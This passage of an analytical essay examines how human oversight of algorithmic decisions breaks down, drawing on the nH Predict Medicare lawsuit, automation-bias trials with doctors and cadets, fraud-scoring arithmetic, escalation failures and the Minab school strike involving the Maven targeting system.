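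It may be hard to find out whether anyone lost a job over the target. A UnitedHealth personnel director swore that the company's records usually give only a code for a departure, such as "voluntary" or "involuntary", and leave out managers' notes.

The case was still some way from trial in the autumn. UnitedHealth had asked to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops courts from second-guessing prices that a company has filed with a regulator. *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) objected that the deadline for such changes had passed more than a year earlier. The District Court's *Scheduling Order* (2026) allowed the defence on 1 September and gave the patients until 14 October to name their experts. By then the court had not ruled on whether nH Predict decided anyone's coverage.

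### What Medicare requires

Walter's case came before the current rules, which the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, issued in 2023. Some took effect in January 2024. A Medicare Advantage insurer must cover whatever traditional Medicare covers, and may apply its own criteria only where Medicare's are not "fully established". It may use prior authorization only to confirm a diagnosis or other medical criteria, or to ensure that care is medically necessary.

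CMS dealt with algorithms more directly in a memo to insurers in February 2024. An insurer may use software to help predict how long a patient will stay, but it can't end coverage based on the prediction alone. It must first reassess the patient's condition. The insurer is also responsible for making sure any algorithm it uses follows Medicare's rules.

The word "alone" makes the memo's rule difficult to apply. NaviHealth's medical director asserted that Walter had recovered and cited the 16.6-day estimate in support, rather than giving the estimate as the only reason she had to leave. An insurer could satisfy the letter of the memo with a sentence like that, so the rule depends on whether a real reassessment took place and whether someone can check.

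Under the memo, the insurer must answer to Medicare even when a contractor runs the software, but the memo doesn't give the insurer the contractor's knowledge or ensure that the insurer regularly uses its control. Humana, another NaviHealth customer, tended in its own policies to use "AI" to mean "augmented intelligence". But where a 2020 policy discussed outside contractors, it referred to "Artificial Intelligence systems" without making that distinction. The U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations took this as a sign that contractors had more latitude to leave people out of decisions. It recommended that CMS require insurers' oversight committees to guard against predictive tools unduly influencing reviewers, who may feel pressure to rubber-stamp the software's suggestions.

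### Announcing a decision made elsewhere

Workers outside health insurance also deliver decisions they had little part in making. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers who regularly used AI systems. Six were doctors, five worked in banking, and five had jobs that the study grouped under management, from fast-paced shift work to recruiting. Each interview lasted about an hour and a half, and the workers demonstrated the systems they used. For each system, the researchers asked who issued the decision, who could contest it, who had to explain it and who suffered when it went wrong. They found AI in three roles.

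The doctors used AI as an assistant that flagged something on a scan or suggested a diagnosis, and the doctor made the decision and answered for it. For the bankers and loan officers, AI was what the study calls an arbiter. An automated underwriting system approved or refused the loan, and staff explained the result to the customer. In the third group, AI acted as a manager, in that people organised their work around its output. This didn't require a formal order, because colleagues' expectations could be enough to make following a recommendation normal.

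Lee and colleagues call the bankers' position "accountability-authority asymmetry", meaning that workers have to answer for outcomes over which authority has moved partly or wholly to a system. They say the authority sat with the underwriting software, which is a little imprecise, because somebody at the bank, or at a firm the bank chose, decided that the software's answer would stand. The loan officer can't ask that person to reconsider a particular customer's case, and the customer may never learn that this person exists.

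The study is small, and the people in each role come almost entirely from one line of work, so it can't show whether the bankers' difficulties come from their position in the chain or from banking. Its categories are still useful because one program can appear in all three roles. UnitedHealth describes nH Predict as an assistant to the care coordinators. If the coordinators had a 1% target to meet, the program was closer to a manager. To the nursing-home employee who hands a patient the notice, the whole arrangement must look like an arbiter.

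Workers in the three positions need different kinds of help. The researchers suggest that a worker who makes the decision needs help checking the AI's output, while one who only explains it needs reasons and alternatives to offer the customer. Workers whom a system directs need a way to examine and dispute its patterns over time. A bank that gave its loan officers an accuracy figure for the underwriting software would be giving them help suited to doctors, who make the decision, even though the loan officers don't.

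### Blame and the nearest person

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Elish, describes how the nearest human operator can take the blame for a failure despite having had little control over the system. The operator protects the system's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Accounts of the accident stressed the operators' mistakes, but a light on the control panel had led them to think a valve was closed when it had stuck open.

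An organisation can make a human reviewer responsible for a system's errors before any occur. In April 2021 a UnitedHealthcare committee considered software that points reviewers to the important evidence in a file. When members asked whether it might introduce bias, they were told that the doctor or nurse reviewing the case had to verify that the evidence was acceptable. This is a sensible safeguard if reviewers can do it, but it also means that any bias they miss counts as their failure.

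So far, though, the nH Predict case has not gone as Elish's idea would predict. Press coverage blamed the algorithm and the insurers, and the families sued companies, not doctors. The medical directors feature mainly in UnitedHealth's defence, which rests on the claim that they made every denial themselves. If the court accepts that claim, the doctors may still become the crumple zone, because any bad denials would then be their mistakes.

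Explanations can also shift blame. Engineers often add explanations that software gives after it makes a decision, hoping to make it easier to hold people responsible. In *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) argue that these explanations can have the opposite effect. The first danger is that people blame someone partly for the reasons they acted on, so a program that appears to give reasons may seem to deserve blame, which takes attention away from its developers.

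The second danger is to the people affected by the decision. If a bank's software tells an applicant that she would have got the loan with $3,000 less debt, she seems to have controlled the outcome, even though she had no say in the rule and didn't know about it when she took on the debt. Lima and colleagues worry that companies could exploit this to turn the people affected into scapegoats. They did not test this in an experiment. Their argument draws on studies in which people blamed AI systems for harm, including one in which they blamed algorithms and human judges to a similar extent for bail decisions, but those studies don't isolate the effect of an explanation.

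Their argument is about people subject to a decision. It probably also applies to people who pass one on, because a caseworker who clicks "agree" beneath a paragraph of reasons appears to have weighed the reasons.

### Could the last person have refused?

One objection is that the last person had the power to say no. That objection holds for NaviHealth's medical director, a licensed doctor whose job was to judge whether Walter still needed care. Walter's notes showed that she couldn't get to the toilet alone, and nothing in the reporting suggests that the director had to accept the estimate. The director seems to meet both of Porter and colleagues' conditions for moral responsibility, a practical choice and foreseeable consequences. The idea of a crumple zone shouldn't be used to excuse someone in that position.

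The reply is weaker for the care coordinators. No rule stopped them from approving more days than the estimate. But if STAT's account of the targets is right, a coordinator who did this often was risking her job. In that case she still bears some responsibility, especially in a case as plain as Walter's, but the people who made it risky to disagree bear more.

The reply fails for the loan officers because they could only refuse to tell the customer, who would still have no loan. Similarly, neither benefits caseworker can prevent a suspension alone. The power to refuse matters little unless the refusal changes the outcome, or at least reaches someone who can change it. The applicant who owed $3,000 too much had even less power, because the software had reached its decision before she saw the explanation.

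Explanations complicate the reply, because a good one gives a person more knowledge, and others can then fairly expect more of her. Suppose nH Predict's output had shown the coordinator that few of the patients used for its 16.6-day estimate lived alone or were allergic to pain medicine, as Walter was. A coordinator who ignored that would deserve more blame than one who saw only the number. An explanation that only lists "age, diagnosis, living situation" gives her no reason to disagree, yet in a later inquiry it may look much like the useful explanation in the file. To use a good explanation, she would also need the time and attention to read it.

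Even when the last person could have refused, other people's decisions still matter. Someone at NaviHealth presumably proposed the 1% target, and someone approved it. Either could have declined, with more time to think than a coordinator has at a bedside. The documents that the Minnesota court has ordered UnitedHealth to produce may show who they were.

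## How well can people judge a recommendation when they see only its last step?

A coordinator who is free to refuse a bad recommendation still has to notice that it is bad. People often don't, and this failure is usually called automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. It can lead people to act on wrong advice, or to overlook a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, a benefits caseworker might stop an honest claimant's money because the system recommended it, or never look at a fraudulent claimant who scored 0.58.

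Rejecting a correct recommendation can be just as harmful as accepting a wrong one. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) recall in *What is Human in Judgment?* that in 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes rejected its combat system's correct identification of an Iranian airliner as civilian and shot the plane down. Simply making reviewers more suspicious therefore won't solve the problem.

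### What reviewers catch

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had taken a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors got the model's recommendations unaltered, and the other half got a set in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six.

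Doctors given unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given advice with planted errors scored 73.3%, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. According to NEJM Clinician, a publication for doctors, about 70% of participants consulted the model. The score for the group given errors covers all six cases, including three with unaltered advice, so the loss on the other three was probably larger. Every doctor had access to AI advice, so the trial can't show how they would have done alone.

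Wrong recommendations mislead experienced people too, though less often than inexperienced ones. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an older study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The first ten suggestions were always right, which gave the readers reason to trust the rest.

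Whether people catch an error also depends on whether they can see it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people in the United States to check ten greenhouse gas figures, each presented as an AI's reading of a table in a company report. The researchers had written the figures and included the kinds of error that language models make. Participants, who could see the table, caught 82% of the mistyped numbers and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that broke a rule about which emissions count, although the rules were at the bottom of every screen.

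Participants spent about as long on the wrong figures as on the right ones, roughly 55 seconds, so they don't seem to have suspected the errors. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth made no difference. People who were sceptical of AI did somewhat better because they accepted fewer wrong figures. When the researchers required a corrected number for every rejected one, participants rejected slightly fewer, but their accuracy did not fall, because they also rejected fewer correct figures.

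The benefits caseworkers are in a worse position than these participants, because if "suspend payment" is wrong because someone chose the 0.60 cut-off for a milder purpose, nothing on their screen shows it.

### Reviews that worked

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) got better results in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Their 72 doctors, also trained in AI, judged six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the advice again contained deliberate errors in three. One group saw only the advice. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a rating of its advice on each case, shown as a number and a traffic light. Each rating was the average of ratings by three language models from different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

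The traffic-light rating for each case probably accounted for most of the effect, because it showed doctors which cases to check more carefully, whereas the benchmark figure was the same for all six. But the trial tested the two together, so it can't separate their effects. Half the cases contained errors, which is presumably far more than a hospital would tolerate, and a warning is most useful when errors are common. The rating is also an automated recommendation itself, and a green light on bad advice could make a doctor trust that advice more.

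Some forms of explanation help and others do harm. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. Some radiologists worked without AI, and the rest received advice from GPT-4, now an old model, in one of three formats.

| Format of the advice | How often the model's first answer was right | Radiologists' gain over no AI | How often they followed the advice when both diagnosis and explanation were wrong |
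|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (could be chance) | 30.6% |
| List of five possible diagnoses | 65% | 2.5 points (could be chance) | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors spot the model's errors. The comparison with the list fits this conclusion, since the list may have looked so complete that doctors stopped thinking of other possibilities. The comparison with the bare diagnosis fits it less well, since radiologists followed wrong advice about 30% of the time in both groups. Part of the gain over the bare diagnosis may have come from the model being right more often when it reasoned in steps. The advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for this, but it disappeared when the researchers compared only cases in which all three formats were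 right or all three were wrong. The model alone also did better than any group of radiologists, so radiologists must sometimes have overridden correct advice.

Kahn and colleagues found that cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, were fairly hard to mislead. They showed 236 cadets pictures of aircraft and asked whether each plane was friendly or hostile. The cadets answered, received advice from a supposed AI or human analyst, and could then change their answers. The researchers compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. When the picture showed enough to settle the question, the cadets followed wrong AI advice 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. Rejecting correct advice was a more common mistake than following wrong advice.

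Kahn and colleagues think military training and familiarity with AI may explain the difference, but say they can't prove it. A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at identifying aircraft. In the practice rounds, before any advice, the cadets were right 77% of the time and the public 52%, about what guessing would give. The public also took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets. If skill at the task mattered, reviewers need enough evidence to form their own view, and a caseworker who sees only "suspend payment" doesn't have it.

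### Two alerts from one source

The traffic light could help because its rating came from models other than the one that gave the advice. A chain can seem to offer a second opinion when it doesn't. The benefits caseworkers may treat "high risk" from the case platform and "suspend payment" from the workflow tool as two reasons to stop the money, although both come from the same score of 0.62.

The difference between a second alert that is independent of the first and one that only repeats it can be large. Suppose 10% of the claimants under review are committing fraud, and an alert is six times as likely for a fraudulent claimant as for an honest one. The odds of fraud start at 1 to 9. One alert multiplies them by 6, giving 6 to 9, or a 40% chance. A second, independent alert multiplies them by 6 again, giving 36 to 9, or 80%. If the second alert only repeats the first, the chance stays at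 40%.

The same calculation can be done with counts of people. Suppose 100 of 1,000 claimants are committing fraud, and the alert flags 60 of them along with 90 of the other 900.

| What the screen shows | Fraudulent | Honest | Chance of fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alerts yet | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| One alert | 60 | 90 | 40% |
| Two independent alerts | 36 | 9 | 80% |
| Two alerts, the second repeating the first | 60 | 90 | 40% |

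The caseworker sees the same screen in the last two rows. If she assumes the alerts are independent, she expects one in five suspensions to be of an honest person, when it may be three in five. Cases in between are probably common. If the two systems share some of their data, the second alert might only double the odds of fraud, which makes the chance of fraud about 57%. She can't tell from the screen which case she is in, because it doesn't show what data each alert used.

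Adding a second person can go wrong in the same way. The European Data Protection Supervisor checks how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) distinguishes two versions of the "four-eyes principle", under which two people check a decision. In one, the second person reviews the first person's decision. In the other, both judge at the same time without knowing each other's view, so neither influences the other.

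Even the parallel version is inadequate if both people start from the same recommendation. Beck and colleagues warn that agreement between reviewers can overstate quality when they have all seen the same suggestion. In the benefits case, the agency's log would show that two people agreed, which looks like strong evidence that the suspension was right, but both saw only the same two words.

### Sixty-three seconds

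Finding out where two alerts came from takes time. A caseworker who receives 400 recommendations in a seven-hour day has 63 seconds for each if she takes no breaks. Participants in Beck and colleagues' experiment averaged 48 seconds on the later tables, with everything they needed on one screen, and still got about a third of the answers wrong. The doctors in the Pakistani trial had twelve and a half minutes per case.

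In *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026), Romanchuk and Bondar argue that when a system produces decisions faster than people can check them, people end up approving decisions they don't understand. They are writing about software teams whose AI agents write code that a person must approve before it goes live. They distinguish formal authority over a decision from the capacity to work out, in the time available, what it is based on and how it might fail. A "responsibility vacuum" exists when a decision has been made and nobody had both the authority and the capacity.

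They call the rate at which decisions arrive *G* and the rate at which a person can properly check them *H*. While *G* is no greater than *H*, the reviewer can understand each decision and answer for it. Once *G* exceeds *H* by some factor, which depends on the work, they say that checking stops influencing the outcome. The reviewer still signs, but relies on substitutes such as passed automatic tests, and the log entry is the same as if they had checked properly. If a reviewer receives 400 benefits files a day and needs five minutes to check each one properly, *G* is 400 and *H* is 84 for a seven-hour day, so *G* is nearly five times *H*.

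They also argue that adding automatic checks makes matters worse, because a busy reviewer will look at the test results instead of the code.

Romanchuk and Bondar make a conceptual argument and present no data. They say they don't need to measure the threshold because it is enough that one exists. Their conclusion is close to true by definition once they assume that every decision needs its own approval, that nobody owns decisions in bulk, and that the organisation prefers speed to care.

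Other steps in the argument are more open to doubt. One is the claim that checking collapses at the threshold instead of declining gradually. Beck and colleagues' participants caught most visible errors in under a minute but missed most of the errors that required a rule to detect, which looks more like a gradual loss in which the difficult checks go first. Some volume of work would overwhelm any number of reviewers, but a particular organisation may not have reached it. A benefits agency has a limited number of claimants, and five caseworkers could give 400 cases five minutes each (ten caseworkers if two people check every case). The traffic-light trial is also a counterexample to the claim that more automatic signals make review worse, at least when the signal is a warning about the case in hand.

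Romanchuk and Bondar may be too optimistic, however, in treating a reviewer's skill as mostly fixed. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper that draws on research into automation, that overseeing AI wears down the abilities that oversight requires. People who approve one request after another stop reading closely and lose practice at the task itself. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Nicolas Spatola (2026) reports a similar effect from his own experiments, in which people came to rely more on systems that gave them direct answers and then missed even obvious errors. Mitchell and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and deliberately slowing them down at important points. Either change would reduce the number of cases each person handles, so an agency that adopts one needs more staff or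 fewer recommendations.

### Sampling, batches and limits

One reply to Romanchuk and Bondar is that nobody needs to check every case. If 12 of the 400 recommendations each day are wrong, a caseworker who checks 84 at random will come across two or three of them, and the other nine or ten will go through. Over a five-day week she will find about 13 errors, or about 25 if an update to the fraud model doubles the error rate, so she would probably notice the update within a week or two. Sampling is therefore a decent way to monitor the chain but a poor way to protect any particular claimant, a point the EDPS also makes. The check comes after the decision has taken effect, and people outside the sample benefit only if someone traces the cause. These figures assume that she recognises every error she sees.

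The EDPS suggests checking a larger share of the cases where risk is high or the system is unsure. In the benefits chain, that would mean looking first at claimants just above 0.60. The caseworkers can't do this because the case platform removes the score.

Romanchuk and Bondar propose three solutions. One is to make someone responsible for a batch of decisions, or for the system, rather than for each decision. An official who answers for a month's suspensions, sees the sampling results and can change the cut-off would have authority and a good deal of relevant knowledge. She could tell a legislature how often the agency is wrong, but she could tell a claimant less about why his money stopped, because she has never looked at his case.

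Another option is to limit the number of cases to what people can check. Who bears the burden of the delay depends on what happens while a case waits. If the benefits agency suspends nobody until a caseworker has spent five minutes on the file, payments continue and the agency bears the cost, including some fraud. If an insurer did the same with requests for nursing-home care, the burden would fall on patients. The agency could also raise the cut-off until only 84 cases a day come through, which would spare most of the borderline claimants but let more fraud pass.

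The remaining option is to let the system decide and hold the organisation liable for the results. Romanchuk and Bondar acknowledge that this still leaves no one responsible for individual decisions. It may also be unavailable where the law requires human oversight.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) takes a broader view of oversight that fits sampling and batching well. It distinguishes people who step in on single outputs as they appear, people who watch performance over days or weeks and can redesign the system, and compliance staff who enforce laws and contracts. On this view, a caseworker with 63 seconds should not be the only safeguard. But the framework assumes that organisations assign these roles deliberately. In a chain of four companies, the people who could redesign the fraud model work for the supplier, while the errors turn up at the agency.

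### What organisations wrongly assume

The EDPS paper lists false assumptions about human oversight, including that a decision is not automated if a person makes the final choice. The EDPS argues that a system that recommends something has already selected data and drawn inferences from it, and that if a reviewer accepts the result because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automatic. It advises organisations to presume that the process is automated where staff rely heavily on recommendations.

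It is hard to tell from the outside whether staff are exercising judgement. Spanish police use a program called VioGén to assess how much danger victims of domestic violence face, and outside auditors found that officers went along with its advice 95% of the time. If the system is wrong 5% of the time, officers who catch every mistake would produce the same figure as officers who overrule one case in twenty at random.

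Organisations also assume that staff can overrule the system in practice. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers were allowed to change a person's category, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or banned changes.

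A system will refer difficult cases to a person only if someone has built it to detect them, and the benefits chain treats a score of 0.62 the same as one of 0.97. Reviewers also cannot make up for a poor system. The EDPS warns that organisations may test less thoroughly if they expect people to catch whatever goes wrong.

Reviewers may also have other priorities. The EDPS describes a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, some of whom received recommendations from an AI designed to reduce bias and some from one that was not. They were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Kennedy, Shukla and colleagues (2025) cite the same study in *Cascade! Human in the loop shortcomings can increase the risk of failures* as evidence that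 human overseers were right only about half the time. Performance targets can have the same effect, as they did in Robodebt, the Australian scheme that sent welfare recipients automated debt notices.

Some of the remedies in the EDPS paper are practical. Reviewers can record their own judgement before they see the system's, much as the West Point cadets did. Another remedy comes from airport security, where software inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately tells screeners whether they spotted them. A benefits agency could likewise mix in invented claimants with wrong recommendations and measure what share its caseworkers catch when they spend 63 seconds on each case. This would provide the kind of measurement that Romanchuk and Bondar's argument lacks.

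### Feeling responsible

One reason to keep a person in the process is that she will feel responsible and take care. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how that feeling changes when software narrows her options. They asked 274 people to oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each time, participants had seven seconds to choose from a list of six actions. A simulated AI greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one available, depending on the group. In the last round every action led to a crash, so that everyone would have a bad outcome in mind when rating their own responsibility from 1 to 7.

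People with one option felt less responsible than those in any other group, and felt that they had known less and done less to cause the crash. The researchers found no significant difference among people with two, four or six options. Every group rated the developer about equally responsible, so people with one option did not simply shift responsibility onto the developer. The one-option group also made the best decisions, because in the earlier rounds the AI never removed the correct action. Having two options rather than six did not improve decisions.

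The participants were volunteers with little experience of drones and nothing at stake, and the experiment measured only what they felt. An official can be responsible without feeling it, or feel responsible without having had any real influence.

That second possibility is a particular danger in chains, where earlier systems remove options before the last person sees them. A caseworker with only an "agree" button is in nearly the same position as the one-option group. If the workflow firm offered her "suspend today" and "suspend on Friday", she might feel as responsible as someone with a full set of choices, though both buttons would stop the claimant's payments. Faas and colleagues warn that designers may be tempted to offer such "pseudo-choices". Their participants could always reject every listed action, but doing so could not save the drone. The one-option group did it only 22 times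 in about 700 decisions.

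## Why do warnings fail to reach someone who can act on them?

Suppose one of the benefits caseworkers does catch a mistake. In a fortnight she sees three suspended claimants who turn out to be honest, and all three have two part-time jobs. She suspects that the fraud model mistakes a second employer for undeclared income. Declining to click "agree" won't protect the next such claimant, because her colleague can click instead. She has to escalate, and for that to work six things have to go right:

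1. Someone notices the problem.
2. She realises that it matters to a decision.
3. She knows whom to tell.
4. She has a channel that leads to the system people are acting on.
5. Her message reaches someone with the authority and the time to stop the decision.
6. That person replies.

The caseworker has managed the first two, but the third is hard because the only supplier she deals with is the workflow firm. The firm will probably close any support request she sends, since its tool is working as designed. Even if the request goes further, an engineer at the fraud model's supplier can change the model but can't restore anyone's payment. A manager at the agency can do that, but can't tell whether the model is wrong. If the caseworker gets no reply, she won't know whether somebody looked into her doubt and dismissed it or nobody read it, so she won't know whether to try again.

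If each of the six conditions held nine times in ten, independently of the others, only 53% of warnings would get through. Training staff until they noticed every problem would raise that to 59%. The conditions are probably not independent, since a badly run organisation is likely to fail several at once, but the arithmetic shows how a chain of attentive people can still lose about half of its warnings.

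### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, American Tomahawk missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Amnesty International puts the death toll at 156, including 120 children, and Iranian state media puts it at 182 or more, including 168 children, according to SAN's *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*.

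The Pentagon investigated but has not published its findings. The fullest account of the investigation, the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, from September, relies on unnamed officials who took part. Readers therefore can't check most details of how the school became a target, though anyone can buy the satellite images.

The images show how the record went out of date. US intelligence had classified the site as a naval facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the most powerful branch of Iran's armed forces, and kept that classification as the site changed. In 2013 the building stood inside the Guard's compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the building had its own entrance, and an image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch. Reuters also found that the school had a website, a finding Military Times repeats.

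In 2019, an intelligence analyst used a digital tool to record remarks about changes at the site, according to people familiar with the investigation. The tool had no link to the official database from which the military develops targets, so the remarks never reached commanders. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), which first reported this, adds that the same building came up for review several more times and nobody updated the database. The reporting does not make clear whether the analyst recognised a school or only saw that something had changed.

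The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends largely on people typing in updates. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB. An analyst who sees a change therefore has to make sure it gets into a second system, and updating that system may be someone else's job.

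Before the war, analysts tried to update thousands of records but could not finish. They began with moving targets and places that threatened American forces, and left fixed buildings until later. That order makes sense if the main worry is a target's location, because buildings don't move, but it is a poor way to find out that a building's use has changed. Records for several targets, including the naval facility beside the school, were more than ten years old when the war began.

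The databases contained automatic alerts that such records needed checking. CNN reported in July, citing three people familiar with the decisions, that senior commanders approved strikes anyway. Two of the three said the commanders wanted to save time and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school. According to Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets* (2026), which summarises the CNN report, a target could join a strike list only with a senior officer's approval. So the alerts did reach people with the authority to stop the strikes.

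The school's site, still under its old classification, then went into the Maven Smart System, software made by the American company Palantir. Maven combines more than 150 sources of data and helps staff select targets and plan strikes. It recommended the site as one of the targets for the first day. Preparing such lists had taken staff hours in earlier conflicts, and people involved in the investigation said that Maven condensed much of the work into several minutes. Under US doctrine, lawyers, commanders and launch crews also take part in the process.

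Officials told the Los Angeles Times that some staff at US Central Command (Centcom), which ran the operation, expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It isn't clear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people who know its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data, but said that users often understand such tools differently from what the contract says. If that happened here, a target without a flag would have looked as if it had passed a check, and staff would have had less reason to check it themselves.

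Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. According to one person familiar with the work, it has found some anomalies. So the check that staff imagined was technically possible, though that doesn't mean Palantir had a duty to provide it.

Specialists in preventing civilian harm might have noticed the school. They map the civilian surroundings of a target and suggest less risky ways to strike it. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had cut most of these teams, and Centcom's had shrunk from ten people to one. Officials said no specialist reviewed the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because someone decided to keep the team out of planning. The review had become routine but was not compulsory. The officials could not say whether it would have raised doubts.

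| Chance to catch the error | What happened | Condition that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst's remarks, 2019 | stayed in a tool with no link to the targeting database | a channel |
| Later reviews of the building | nobody updated the record | unclear: noticing the change or passing it on |
| Alerts about old records | commanders went ahead | time, and perhaps knowing why it mattered |
| Flag from Maven | staff expected one, Palantir says this was not its job | someone to notice |
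| Civilian-harm review | did not take place | someone to notice |

No commander received the analyst's remarks about this particular building. The alerts that commanders did receive showed only that a record was old, and many records were old. A commander who had seen "last checked more than ten years ago" beside one target after another would have learnt little from seeing it again beside this one. If somebody had attached the 2019 remarks to the alert, it would have been much harder to dismiss.

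### Humans or AI?

After the strike, critics suspected that an AI system had picked the school. In March, Albergotti (2026) reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, an article for the news site Semafor, that human error was to blame, citing former military officials and people who knew about parts of the campaign. They said analysts had missed the changes in the satellite images and the public information about the school, or had failed to enter this information in the database. AI mostly helps the military find unknown or moving targets, whereas people would have chosen the Minab compound in advance as a fixed target. Software that can read far more material than an analyst might have caught the error, as might an internet search.

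Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, also told Military Times that AI was not the main problem, though he had no inside knowledge of the strike.

The officials involved in the investigation named heavy reliance on AI as one of several causes, along with rushed planning, gaps in the information about the site and the cuts to civilian protection. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a post on an international law blog, objects to asking whether an AI system mistook the school for a military target, because the question treats the software as a separate source of error when it is one part of a larger arrangement of people and machines.

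Nothing public shows that a model classified the school as a naval facility, since people had done that years before. In that sense the humans were at fault, and the automatic alerts about old records were right. But Maven may have made the old error harder to catch, by speeding up the preparation of the list and by leading some staff to believe that it was checking the data. The best counterargument is that without Maven, staff would have worked from the same record, under the same order to hit an enormous number of targets. American forces struck more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds, and no method of preparing a list at that scale leaves much time for each entry. The reporting can't settle whether commanders would have demanded so many targets without such software.

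The officials who worked on the investigation were better placed to know than Albergotti's sources, who largely described normal practice and spoke before the investigation produced a report. But the officials may have had their own reasons to emphasise software and budget cuts over commanders' choices.

Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran the Pentagon's Maven programme, accepts parts of both views. He told Albergotti that reliance on machine outputs might cut short "critical human review". According to The Decoder, he also said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. Karen Gibson, a former director of intelligence at Centcom, likewise insisted that a commander, not a machine or a software engineer, would ultimately be held responsible.

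Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) bases its criticism on the laws of war, which require attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, and rejects the idea of a "blameless mistake". United Nations investigators went further in September, finding reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime and that the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence".

### What the investigation has not passed on

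The general who led the investigation submitted a report to Centcom in April. The Pentagon had not released it by late September, and news coverage up to early December does not mention its release.

Military commanders need the findings as much as the public does, because other records may be just as old. In *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Zachary Cohen reported for CNN in July that Centcom had restricted what investigators learnt from interviews to a handful of officers, although commanders who were still launching strikes could have used it to avoid mistakes. He also reported that no one had ordered the last stage of the usual damage assessment, in which analysts review all the satellite images and other intelligence about a strike. These claims also come from unnamed sources. But a US official told Cohen that the independent investigation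 replaced that stage, and that the delay was due to failures that went back years and needed more examination.

If Cohen's sources are right, one warning failed because the people who had the information could not or would not send it to those making the next decisions, and the lesson of that failure did not get through for the same reason. Legal duties to report incidents would help, but they begin only after the harm.

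### Opposite instructions over Überlingen

At Minab, most of the warnings got lost. Warnings can also arrive in time but contradict each other, as they did over Überlingen, a town on Lake Constance in southern Germany.

Large airliners carry a traffic alert and collision avoidance system, or TCAS, which tracks nearby aircraft. It first alerts the crew to a possible conflict, and if the danger grows it issues a "resolution advisory", an instruction to climb or descend. The systems on two converging aircraft coordinate, so one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend".

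On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 carrying cargo to Brussels and a Tupolev 154 flying from Moscow to Barcelona were approaching the same point at 36,000 feet. Skyguide's air traffic control centre in Zurich was responsible for both. The BFU, Germany's air accident investigator, reconstructed the last minute before the collision from recordings made in the aircraft and on the ground.

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
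|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS alerts the Boeing's crew to traffic |
| about 40 | the controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS advises the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb |
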